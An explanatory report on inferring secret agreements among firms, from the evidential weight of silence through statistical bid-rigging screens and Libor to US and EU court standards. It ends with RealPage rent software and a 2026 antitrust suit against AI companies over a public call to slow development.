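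Hagen also doubts that scientists always look closely. Reviewers may not examine a result they expected and welcomed, and a few doctored studies could sway the answer to a question that few studies have addressed. This is a fair warning about narrow questions, but it has much less force for a question that thousands of researchers in rival countries have studied with different methods.

Grimes cites tobacco as a case where outside science defeated a powerful industry, since researchers showed that smoking causes cancer despite the companies' efforts to obscure it. But experiments on smoking could not show what the companies had agreed among themselves, which still took witnesses or documents to establish.

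### When silence counts

These objections weaken the argument from silence but don't defeat it. Silence is stronger evidence against a claim when more people would have to know, when they could gain more by speaking, and when hostile observers were in a position to check.

The headcount should include only people who would understand what they were hiding. That might be a few hundred people for a Moon hoax, and it would be tens of thousands for fabricated climate data.

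Cartel insiders can escape a fine or earn a reward by talking, while intelligence officers who talk risk prison. Ten years of silence is therefore better evidence against a cartel than against an intelligence operation of the same size, provided the cartel's members knew they could benefit from talking.

Silence from hostile observers can be stronger evidence against a hoax than silence from many insiders. Hagen quotes the sociologist Ted Goertzel's remark that Soviet astronomers, among others, tracked the Apollo 11 flight. Hagen thinks this matters because some of these people had a strong interest in exposing a fake, and he faults Grimes for using only numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviets had an 80% chance of detecting a fake flight and a 90% chance of then announcing it. The probability of their silence, if the flight was fake, is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%, so their silence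 divides the odds of a hoax by about 3.6. At Grimes's lowest rate, 57 years of silence from 300 loyal insiders reduces the odds by only 7%.

Soviet tracking could show that a craft flew to the Moon but not, by itself, that anyone was on board. Someone who believes in a hoax could also say that the Soviets helped to hide it. This would explain their silence, but the theory would then need a reason for them to give up a huge propaganda victory over their main rival. Needing that reason would lower its prior odds.

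Silence is also weak evidence against a plot if a leak would not have reached us. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) mentions a speaker on the BBC's *Thought for the Day* who used Grimes's model as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, arguing that nobody had exposed a hoax in two thousand years. But if someone did talk in the first century, we would know only if a record had survived. Silence about a plot alleged last month also means very little, because investigations take time.

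For the three petrol stations, silence is almost worthless as evidence. Only three people would have to know about an agreement, and even at Grimes's highest rate, the probability that one of them would expose it within five years is about 0.4%. The driver has to look for other evidence, starting with the prices.

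## Which patterns in data point to collusion?

The matching prices the driver noticed were weak evidence because a station owner acting alone would often match the neighbours too. Behaviour that would cost each firm money if it were acting alone is better evidence. A selfish firm rarely turns down easy profit for years, so the probability of a whole market doing so without collusion (the denominator of the likelihood ratio) is small.

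Economists use this principle to design screens, which are statistical tests for patterns in prices or bids that are typical of collusion. Many screens use bids for public contracts, because governments often publish them. Usually each firm submits a sealed bid and the lowest wins. A cartel chooses the winner in advance, and the other members submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win but make the auction look competitive.

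### Cover bids on Long Island

In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Porter and Zona (1993) studied bids for state highway contracts on Long Island, New York. They knew which firms the authorities suspected of forming a ring. On most jobs, several members of the ring bid, but only one bid seriously.

When firms compete, the firm with the lowest costs tends to bid lowest and the firm with the next lowest costs second, so costs should help to predict the order of the losers as well as the winner. Porter and Zona found this pattern among the firms outside the bidding ring. Inside the ring, the ranking of the higher bids had no relation to costs and did not resemble the pattern for the ring's lowest bid. A firm that intends to lose doesn't need to work out what the job would cost, because it only has to bid more than the chosen winner.

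This comparison helps rule out the explanation that the suspected firms had different costs from everyone else. A competing firm with unusual costs would win more or less often, but its losing bids would still follow those costs.

The method works only when there is a list of suspects and the ring is careless about its cover bids, so it would have missed the more careful Ticino road builders in *Swimming in Dark Water*.

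### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

In the early 1990s, dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer posts one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and earns the difference, called the spread. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞). The remaining prices were multiples of 25 cents, so the spread on these stocks was almost always at least 25 cents.

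If every dealer buys at $20 and sells at $20.25, one who sells at $20.125 instead would halve the profit on each share but should attract orders from the others. In most of these stocks, no dealer did this. Christie and Schultz tested several innocent explanations, including that dealers in thinly traded stocks might need wide spreads and that traders might round prices to bargain faster. Neither these nor the other factors that economists thought affected spreads could explain the missing quotes.

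Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) show in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together. Their costs can hardly have halved overnight, so costs had not been keeping the spreads wide.

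Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd eighth quotes*, offered a rival explanation, preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whoever has the best quote. A dealer who offers a better price then gains little business, so keeping spreads wide costs a lone dealer much less than it seems. This objection is serious because it applies to the principle behind the test. But spreads fell after the newspaper stories, even though the stories did not change how brokers chose dealers.

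In August 1996 the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, reported that dealers had widely followed a pricing convention that "was not the result of natural economic forces". Traders told the SEC that the convention was a tradition and the "professional" way to trade, and several said that senior colleagues had trained them to follow it. The artificial pattern was visible in dealers' price quotes, but only testimony could show how dealers kept it going, because a custom learned on the job leaves the same gaps in the data as a secret agreement.

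### Losers who stay losers

Japan's national government has bought most of its construction work by sealed bid with a secret maximum price. If every bid is above the maximum, officials announce the lowest bid without naming the bidder, and the same firms bid again, typically 30 minutes later. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) used these second rounds to look for collusion in about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion.

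If two competing firms bid almost the same amount in the first round, they probably have similar costs. The runner-up should therefore beat the leader in the second round about half the time. It has a slight advantage, because it knows that it lost narrowly, while the leader knows only that its bid was lowest.

Kawai and Nakabayashi's 2014 draft includes 2,160 auctions that went to a second round after the two lowest first-round bids differed by no more than 1% of the maximum price. If the firms were competing, we would expect the runner-up to overtake the lowest bidder in roughly 1,080 of them. It did so in 56, or 2.6%, including seven ties.

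Kawai and Nakabayashi tested whether the leader stayed ahead because its costs were slightly lower. They compared the runner-up with the third-placed firm in auctions where those two bids were as close as the leader's and runner-up's. The third-placed firm overtook the runner-up in 2,555 of 5,218 auctions, or 49%. If small cost differences had kept the leader ahead, they would have kept the runner-up ahead of the third-placed firm too.

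Thin profit margins probably don't explain why the runner-up didn't bid lower. Some auctions went to a third round, and in some of those the runner-up then bid much less, so it could presumably have afforded a lower bid in the second round. Even in these auctions, it had almost never beaten the leader in that round.

In hundreds of second rounds of bidding, the first-round runner-up lost by a tiny margin, but it almost never won by one. A firm can't reliably lose so narrowly unless it has a good idea of what its rival will bid, so private communication is much more likely than silent imitation.

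The same pattern appears in the bids of about 90 firms that Japan's competition authority, the JFTC, prosecuted during those years. Kawai and Nakabayashi found it at more than 1,000 firms. In the published version, these firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total, compared with 7,600 in the draft. The number of rigged auctions could be higher or lower, since a flagged firm may have won some of its contracts honestly and the test may have missed other rings.

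### The gap next to the winning bid

A rebid test works only where firms bid twice, but the test in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) needs only one round. The paper measured how far each bid was from the best rival bid in about 7,100 Japanese city auctions and 78,000 national ones. Near-ties were strikingly rare, even though half of the losing bids in the city auctions exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2% of the maximum price.

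A gap just above the winning bid means that the winner could have asked for slightly more and still won. To see why a competing firm would not leave that money behind, let *b* be its bid, *c* its cost and D₀ its chance of winning. If it raises the bid by a fraction *r*, its chance falls to D₁. Its bid makes sense only if raising it would not increase the expected profit:

(b(1 + r) − c)D₁ ≤ (b − c)D₀

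Rearranging gives

(1 + r)D₁ − D₀ ≤ (c/b)(D₁ − D₀)

A higher bid can't improve the chance of winning, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. That leaves

(1 + r)D₁ ≤ D₀

If a firm is competing, raising its bid by 1% must reduce its chance of winning by about 1% or more, whatever its costs are. If a small increase would lose it almost no contracts, the bids are not competitive.

Chassang and colleagues illustrate this with the city of Tsuchiura, where other research had found signs of collusion before October 2009. Raising a bid there by 0.08% would have barely changed the chance of winning. By this test alone, at most 87% of the bids could have been competitive.

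Cutting bids was also attractive. A 2% cut would have raised the chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%, increasing expected profit unless the firm's cost was above about 97% of its bid. A firm with costs that high would have had reason not to cut its bid, but even more reason to raise it. Chassang and colleagues combined the two tests, added a check for tied bids and assumed firms charge at least 2.5% above cost. They found that at most 40% of the bids could have been competitive.

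They also considered several innocent explanations:

- **Rounding.** If firms bid in round numbers, the gap should appear at every price level. It was much smaller among low bids.
- **Later renegotiation.** A firm might not care about its exact bid if it expects to renegotiate. But these contracts tied payment for extra work to the original bid, so a higher bid would still have paid.
- **Mistakes.** Random errors would fill the gap.
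- **Busy firms.** A firm with little spare capacity has higher costs, which make a higher bid more attractive.

The JFTC investigated four rings whose members bid in the national auctions. After its inquiries began, the gap disappeared for three of them. The fourth, makers of pre-stressed concrete, initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

Firms that aren't colluding can still fail the test, for instance if they have consistently wrong beliefs about their rivals. The test also can't distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion.

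### Narrow wins by the usual supplier

Cartels often let each member keep its existing customers. But the firm that already holds a contract also tends to win honest auctions, because it knows the job or has a depot nearby. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes a test that distinguishes collusion from these honest advantages by looking only at very close auctions. If firms are competing, a narrow win is nearly a matter of luck, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be equally likely to be the existing supplier.

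In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, rigged auctions to supply milk to schools. About 80% of narrow winners there already held the contract, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, the figures were close to 50% and 43%. Existing suppliers outside Cincinnati also won often, but without this suspicious pattern in close auctions.

Some cartels take turns instead, so the winner is usually a firm that has won little work lately. A busy firm may also bid higher for honest reasons, and close auctions again help to tell this apart from collusion. In *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto applied this version of the test to five places. They concluded that at least about 3% of Indonesia's public auctions and at least 5% of its electronic ones were not competitive. They could not reject competition in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta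 or California, where firms may have competed or may have colluded in some other way.

### A manipulation that a screen missed

Libor was an interest rate based on banks' daily reports of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. In 2008 The Wall Street Journal alleged that some banks were underreporting their rates, which would have made them look healthier than they were. In *Libor manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and Seow (2012) compared Libor with other short-term rates, and each bank's reports with the cost of insuring its debt, from January 2007 to May 2008. They found some odd reports but judged the evidence "inconsistent with a material manipulation" of the one-month dollar rate.

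*Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Abrantes-Metz and Sokol, 2012) reports that Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay British and American regulators $453 million for manipulating Libor between 2005 and 2009. The screen covered only months within those years, so it had no clean months for comparison.

The manipulation could also be very small. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* reproduces messages in which a trader asks for the three-month rate to be as high as possible. The employee who submits the bank's figure offers 5.37%, and the trader settles for 5.36%. The dollar rate was then the average of the middle eight of 16 reports, so a bank that changed its report by 0.01 percentage points could move the rate by at most 0.00125 points. On $100 billion of contracts, that is still about $310,000 over three months, but a statistician comparing Libor with other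 rates would not notice the shift.

*How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, a Competition Policy International paper by two of the screen's creators, points out that their August 2008 draft had identified several unexpected patterns. The screen's conclusion also concerned the one-month rate, while the trader's request concerned the three-month rate. Finding no material manipulation of one rate in particular months does not show that Libor was never manipulated.

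### Suspicious prices after a hurricane

Petrol prices jumped after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast in August 2005. Congress ordered the FTC to look for manipulation and "price gouging". Congress's test for gouging was in effect a simple screen. A firm failed if its average price was higher in September than in August, unless its costs or national and international trends explained the rise.

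The FTC tested 30 refiners, 23 wholesalers and 24 retailers for high prices, and 15 of the 77 failed. When it looked further, regional or local market trends appeared to explain the prices of nearly all 15. The test had left out local causes, so a firm could fail just because its area was unusually short of fuel. Screens for collusion go wrong in the same way when they omit an ordinary cause.

The FTC also investigated whether refiners had held back supply. A refiner acting alone loses sales if it leaves a plant idle when prices are high, so unexplained idle plants across the industry would have been good evidence of coordination. FTC (2006) testimony to the Senate describes an investigation with more than 65 interviews and 139 legal demands for information. The FTC found that refiners had run their plants as hard as they could sustain and had scheduled maintenance for periods of low demand.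 It found no illegal manipulation, and judged the price rises to be roughly what supply and demand would predict after the loss of so much refining and pipeline capacity.

People can also read too much into an inquiry that finds no national manipulation, because it does not show that every local market is competitive. In 2007 a federal judge allowed one oil refiner to buy another, citing the FTC's statements to Congress that the markets were competitive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* called this a judicial misunderstanding. Leibowitz was dissenting from a follow-up report in which the FTC and the Justice Department attributed the price rises of spring and summer 2006 to market factors.

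### How many flagged markets are guilty?

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 markets have a cartel, and that a screen catches 80% of the cartels and wrongly flags 10% of the other markets. It flags 135 markets, 40 with a cartel and 95 without, so only about 30% of the flagged markets have a cartel.

A flag is quite strong evidence of a cartel, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, but cartels are rare enough here that a flagged market still probably does not have one. Of the 865 markets the screen does not flag, ten (about 1.2%) have a cartel.

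It is tempting to improve such a screen by making it catch more cartels. Reducing false alarms helps more.

| Cartels caught | Honest markets flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged markets with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 135 | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 80% | 2% | 59 | 68% |
| 40% | 2% | 39 | 51% |

A screen that misses most cartels but rarely flags an honest market gives more trustworthy results than one that catches every cartel but also flags 10% of honest markets. Chassang and colleagues made their tests cautious in this way because a formal investigation is costly for an honest firm. The tests pass any firm whose bids could be competitive under some set of beliefs about its rivals.

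Repeated testing produces more false alarms. By 2006 the FTC's economists were tracking petrol prices in about 360 cities. If a weekly test wrongly flagged each city one time in a hundred, it would produce three or four false alarms a week even if no city had a cartel.

A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the 135 flagged markets go through another screen with the same error rates. It flags 32 of the 40 with a cartel and about 9.5 of the other 95, so 77% of the markets flagged twice have a cartel. But if the same innocent cause, such as a local fuel shortage, triggers both screens, the second will flag most of the markets without a cartel again, and the share with a cartel will barely rise above 30%.

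### Machine-learning screens

Researchers can give a program many tenders, some they believe were rigged and others they believe were honest, and let it find the differences instead of choosing one suspicious pattern in advance. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, did this with Swiss, Italian and Japanese data and classified about 90% of the groups of bidders correctly.

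The honest tenders in the Japanese data, which come from Okinawa, all date from after the JFTC had acted against the cartel. By then Okinawa had also begun inviting more firms to bid and had stopped revealing their names beforehand. A program trained on these tenders may partly have learned to recognise the new rules instead of the absence of a cartel.

Markets that the program has never seen are harder to judge. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* reports an average accuracy of 84% across 12 markets when a program trained on some markets judged others. A program that always answered "honest" would be right for 62% of the tenders in the full dataset. Accuracy of 84% would be much less useful in ordinary markets. If the program misjudged 16% of cartels and 16% of honest markets, it would flag 42 of our 50 cartels and 152 of the 950 honest markets, so only 22%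 of its flags would be correct.

*Recurrent losers* (2026) uses the network of bidders on Philippine public works to look for firms that may bid only to lose. Some honest firms also lose constantly. In auctions with ten equally matched bidders, a firm has about a 4% chance of losing 30 times in a row (0.9³⁰), so we would expect about 42 of 1,000 honest firms to have such a record. A losing record is more suspicious if the firm always loses to the same winner.

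*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) applies the approach to power generators, which can raise the price by keeping plants switched off. The principle about lone firms is less useful there, because a large enough generator can profit from withholding power on its own.

### From a flag to a case

Suspicious bidding patterns can help investigators decide where to look. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, in *Screening for Bid Rigging—Does It Work?* (2018), describe a screen of Swiss road-building contracts that picked out a group of firms nobody had reported. The Swiss competition commission opened an investigation and sanctioned the firms in 2016. Bids alone rarely reveal who agreed to what, but investigators can find out by searching offices and offering leniency. In the United States, according to Chassang and Kawai, suspicious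 bidding by itself often does not justify legal action.

Firms that know about a test for collusion may change their bids to pass it. In a field experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi told some Japanese firms about evidence of bid-rigging in their own bids. Afterwards those firms passed the test, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding and had learned to hide it. Chassang and colleagues argue that a well-designed test still hurts a cartel that adapts, because it leaves the members fewer ways to collude. For example, closing the gap next to the winning bid makes it more tempting for a designated loser to undercut the winner. A cartel can be worse off and still exist, though, so firms that pass a well-known test may still be colluding.

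Public buyers can also respond to a suspicious pattern without proving collusion, by changing the auction rules and watching prices. Some Japanese cities set a minimum price so that a cartel could no longer punish a disloyal member by bidding extremely low. A price floor should not lower bids among competing firms, but Chassang and Kawai report that winning bids fell in the auctions that were probably rigged. Japan's construction ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price, which should raise prices if firms are competing. Prices fell instead, apparently because the subjective scores left cartels unsure that their chosen member would win.

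## When do courts infer a secret agreement?

To win a cartel case in the United States, a prosecutor or plaintiff has to show that the firms agreed. A suspicious pattern in prices or bids is not enough. The main law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A firm doesn't break it by setting a high price on its own or by copying its rivals.

A tape or a confession can show a secret agreement. Without one, plaintiffs start from parallel conduct, meaning similar behaviour by several parties, whether or not they agreed to it. They then add plus factors, further evidence that supports inferring an agreement.

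A private lawsuit usually has to get past a judge twice before a jury hears it. First, the defendants ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and the judge rules on that request assuming the facts in the complaint are true. If the complaint survives, the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' documents and question their staff, a stage called discovery. The defendants can then ask for summary judgment, which ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs.

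### One letter to eight distributors

In 1934 Interstate Circuit ran most of the leading cinemas in several Texas cities. Its manager wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from later showing their best films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. Each copy of the letter named all eight distributors. The distributors then imposed the restrictions in four cities.

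In 1939, the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors, although no witness had described one. The vote was five to three, according to Ballotpedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc., et al. v. United States*. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. Each risked losing business if it complied alone, but all could gain if they all complied. The new terms also differed sharply from past practice.

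The distributors did not call as witnesses the senior managers who would have known whether there was a deal. The managers' silence was good evidence of an agreement, because they had every reason to deny one if they truthfully could. The Court added that it was enough for the distributors to have joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited", even if they had exchanged no promises.

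Film distributors won a similar case in 1954. All of them had refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore, but each had its own reason to prefer downtown cinemas, which drew bigger audiences. The Court said that parallel conduct is evidence of an agreement but is not itself an offence.

### Televisions that were too cheap

Zenith and another American television maker accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of a more elaborate plot. The companies had supposedly agreed to sell televisions in America at a loss for two decades, using profits from high prices in Japan, and to raise prices once their American rivals collapsed. In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the evidence was insufficient for a trial.

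The majority thought the plot made little economic sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that the companies lost $100 million a year for 20 years and could have earned 5% interest on the money. They would need an extra $265 million a year for the next 20 years to break even. Each company would also be tempted to let the others bear the losses, and high prices later would attract new competitors. After two decades, Zenith and another American firm, RCA, still had the largest market shares.

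Zenith had evidence of other agreements, including one on minimum prices for exports to America. But minimum prices would have helped Zenith by making its rivals' televisions more expensive. As with the lightbulb cartel, proving these agreements didn't prove the one Zenith alleged.

The Court held that plaintiffs whose claim makes no economic sense need more persuasive evidence than usual. In other words, a claim with low prior odds needs a high likelihood ratio. They must also offer evidence "that tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Conduct that fits competition and conspiracy equally well has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it cannot support a case by itself.

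Justice White, dissenting, accused the majority of doing the jury's job by assuming, for example, that the Japanese companies cared more about profit than growth. He also cited an expert who argued that high prices in Japan had reduced sales there and pushed more televisions into America, which could have hurt Zenith even if the companies had no plan to bankrupt it. The majority's scepticism about the plot seems justified, but White was right that motive is a question of fact.

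### Telephone companies that stayed at home

The 1986 ruling concerned cases that had already been through discovery. Two decades later, the Court raised the bar for getting that far.

After the breakup of AT&T in 1984, regional companies each dominated local phone service in their own area. A 1996 law required them to share their networks with new competitors. Customers later sued the four companies that remained after mergers, claiming that all four obstructed the newcomers and that none seriously tried to compete in another's territory. The head of one company had said that competing that way might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right.

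In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Souter (2007) explained why the Court dismissed a complaint that phone companies had agreed to obstruct newcomers and not to compete with each other. Each company had its own reason to obstruct newcomers, because the law made it supply them with equipment at wholesale rates. There was also an "obvious alternative explanation" for why the companies stayed out of each other's territories. As former monopolists, they were used to having a territory to themselves, and each could stay in its own and expect its neighbours to do the same.

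A complaint must therefore contain facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with)" an agreement. Souter said the facts need only raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will produce evidence of one, not show that an agreement is probable.

Souter also worried about cost. Discovery can account for as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit, and a company may settle a weak claim to avoid paying for discovery. In this case, lawyers would have had to search seven years of records at four huge companies for an agreement that the complaint did not tie to any date, place or person. The dissenting judges thought a trial judge could limit the search.

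The rule is hard on plaintiffs because the best evidence of a secret agreement is often in files they can't see unless they already have some evidence. Some complaints still pass. In a suit over music downloads, the Second Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that customers had alleged enough facts to suggest that record companies had agreed on prices and terms. Among other things, the customers alleged that the companies hid contract clauses guaranteeing each of them terms as good as its rivals'.

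### The "colusive" email

Four mobile carriers sold about 90% of US text messaging. Between 2005 and 2008 they raised the price of a single message from as little as two cents to 20 cents, while their costs were falling. They also belonged to the same trade association. Customers sued over the price, and a federal appeals court in Chicago let the case proceed in 2010. The customers spent three years searching for proof in discovery but still lost.

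The plaintiffs' main evidence in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* was an email in which Adrian Hurditch, a T-Mobile executive, called his company's latest price rise "colusive". Posner (2015) read it alongside an earlier email, in which Hurditch complained that the other carriers were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow". If the carriers had made a deal, T-Mobile would have been under pressure to follow, so Hurditch probably meant tacit collusion, which is legal.

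Hurditch had also asked a colleague to delete some emails. Posner thought Hurditch might have done so only because he regretted insulting his bosses, and pointed out that a company destroying evidence would hardly have kept the email that said "colusive".

The prices didn't look much like a cartel's either. The carriers raised them in ten separate steps. T-Mobile charged five cents less than Sprint for most of the period, and AT&T waited months to see how the public reacted to Sprint's increase. The carriers also had little to gain from an agreement, because heavy users were moving to monthly bundles, which the alleged cartel did not cover. Sprint estimated that one of its increases would cost most customers still outside the bundles 74 cents a month.

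The strongest evidence against the carriers was probably a message in which an AT&T executive told the head of the trade association that the carriers usually gave one another "a heads up" before any big move. Posner discounted this because price rises did not closely follow the meetings and nobody could show what the carriers had told one another. That seems generous to the carriers, since advance notice can help rivals coordinate without a simultaneous price rise. But the words he quoted do not mention prices, and he concluded that the evidence as a whole fitted independent behaviour equally well.

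### The European test

In 1984 the European Commission decided that about 40 producers of wood pulp, the raw material for paper, had coordinated their prices. The producers announced prices every quarter, often at similar times and in similar amounts. In its Wood Pulp judgment of 1993, the European Court of Justice said that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

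Court-appointed experts found another explanation. Paper makers wanted to know the price of pulp in advance, so producers announced it each quarter. The news spread quickly because buyers dealt with several suppliers and passed on what they heard, and the trade press published the prices. Each part of the market had relatively few large sellers, so a producer had little to gain from undercutting the others. The Court annulled most of the Commission's findings.

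This test looks stricter than the American one, but it applies when the authority's only evidence is parallel conduct. If investigators find notes of a price-fixing meeting, the firms can't defeat the case just by offering an innocent explanation for their prices.

### Which plus factors are strongest?

Leslie (2025) notes in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* that US courts have recognised dozens of plus factors but never compiled a complete list. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011) complain in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* that lawyers usually list these factors without saying how much each one proves. They propose ranking them with probability theory and call the strongest "super plus factors". In this report's terms, a strong plus factor has a high likelihood ratio.

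*The Economics of Collusion* (2014), a set of slides on related work by Marshall and Marx, names two super plus factors, transfers between firms and the sharing of sensitive information. Applying the same principle to other common plus factors gives roughly this order:

| Plus factor | Example | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between rivals to even out their sales | Lysine makers agreed to buy from members that had sold less than their quota | Very strong, since a lone firm has little reason to compensate a rival |
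| Private exchange of current prices, sales or plans | The vitamin cartel's regular meetings | Very strong if the information is detailed and secret |
| Several firms start telling sales staff to put price before volume | The vitamin makers did this just before the alleged conspiracy | Strong, since it makes a lone firm lose customers |
| Sudden, identical changes to complicated prices | Alleged at first against the text-message carriers | Strong if there is no common cause |
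| Conduct that would cost a lone firm money | Missing odd eighths on NASDAQ | Varies, since tacit collusion may explain it |
| Chances to meet | Trade associations | Weak, since honest rivals meet too |
| Few firms and similar products | Petrol stations in a small town | Weak alone, since these conditions also help tacit collusion |

A price rise is stronger evidence of a secret agreement when buyers can invite other suppliers to bid, as towns can. Kovacic and colleagues cite a case about chemicals sold to towns in Alabama, in which the judges thought suppliers could hardly keep raising prices and still hold the same contracts year after year without communicating. Drivers can't haggle with a petrol station, so matching petrol prices are weaker evidence.

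Evidence about how buyers respond to price can also be read in different ways. Leslie lists demand that barely responds to price as a plus factor, because it makes a cartel more profitable and so more likely to begin with. Posner suggests that the opposite could be evidence of an agreement, because sellers whose customers respond strongly to price would normally be tempted to cut it, which makes high prices harder to explain without an agreement.

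*The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* (Leslie, 2023) explains that plaintiffs don't need any particular plus factor. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (Leslie, 2021) criticises judges for examining plus factors one at a time. Suppose the prior odds of a cartel are 1 to 19, and there are three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Any one of them raises the probability from 5% to only 14%, but together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 59%. This calculation only works if the pieces are independent. A small number of sellers and a run of matching prices are not, because having few sellers helps to explain why prices match.

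### Do real cartels escape?

Leslie's main complaint is that US courts have made the most likely cartels the hardest to prove. A cartel is easiest to run in a market with few firms, because fewer people have to agree and keep quiet. Yet judges often reason that firms in such a market don't need to conspire because they can just watch one another, though the lamp and lysine makers found they had to talk. Leslie replies that talking still helps firms negotiate prices, avoid misunderstandings and arrange to punish cheats.

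An example with invented figures shows what each side gets right. Suppose 30% of markets with three sellers have a cartel, and prices rise together in 90% of those with a cartel and 60% of those without. Suppose also that 2% of markets with 30 sellers have a cartel, and prices rise together in 50% of those with a cartel and 5% of those without.

A joint price rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the small market and 10 in the large one, so the judges are right that it proves less when there are few sellers. But after the price rise, the probability of a cartel is 39% in the small market and only 17% in the large one, because a cartel was more likely in the small market to begin with. A judge who discounts the price rise because there are few sellers, but ignores this higher starting probability, will underestimate the chance of a cartel.

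The usual reply is that a looser standard would punish ordinary competition. Posner asks what price a seller could safely charge if tacit collusion were illegal. A new firm that charged the going rate might break the law, and judges would have to decide what a reasonable price was, much as regulators once did for public utilities.

This is a good answer to the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, who wants to ban tacit collusion, but not to Leslie, who would still require an agreement and wants judges to get better at weighing the evidence for it. The better reply to Leslie is that mistaken verdicts discourage firms from behaving as they should. But the Supreme Court made that point about price cuts, which are usually good for buyers. Discouraging some innocent price rises would do less harm, so there is a case for letting more of these suits reach a jury.

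### Rents and shared software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 the news site ProPublica reported that the software used private data from competing landlords. Tenants sued, and in 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued too.

Rising rents alone would prove little, since a housing shortage can raise them without any coordination. The important plus factor was the landlords' sharing of private data. In 2023 Waverly Crenshaw, a federal judge in Tennessee, let the tenants' main case proceed. He reasoned that each landlord had handed over its data knowing that its competitors would do the same and that the software would use all of it to recommend rents. This resembles the reasoning about the Texas cinemas, with RealPage in the place of the cinema manager.

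But the landlords could reject the recommendations, which is one reason Crenshaw did not treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing. The tenants would also have to show that it did more harm than good. Hotel guests lost their appeal in a 2025 case about pricing software used by Las Vegas hotels. They were not claiming that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

In the RealPage case, the landlords' dealings with the company are good evidence that they agreed to supply data, but whether they also agreed to charge the recommended rents is a separate question. According to the Justice Department, one landlord called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". This is better evidence than Hurditch's email because the landlord said how the coordination supposedly worked, but it is still only one person's opinion.

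By October 2025 more than two dozen companies had agreed to pay the tenants over $141 million in total. That November the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, under which the company would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents and would accept a monitor. The proposal included no fine or admission of wrongdoing. Settlements like these do not establish whether the landlords agreed on rents.

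### A public call to slow AI

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support that day.

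The claim is undecided. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the companies as accused of "publicly agreeing", so the alleged agreement is not hidden coordination as defined here. Much of the argument will probably be about what the leaders' public statements amounted to, since nobody disputes that they made them.

The plaintiffs can argue that Amodei's essay, like the cinema manager's letter, was an invitation that each rival accepted knowing that the others had received it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement by AI company employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, a slowdown by all four would be harder to explain without an agreement. Altman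 said that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on safety.

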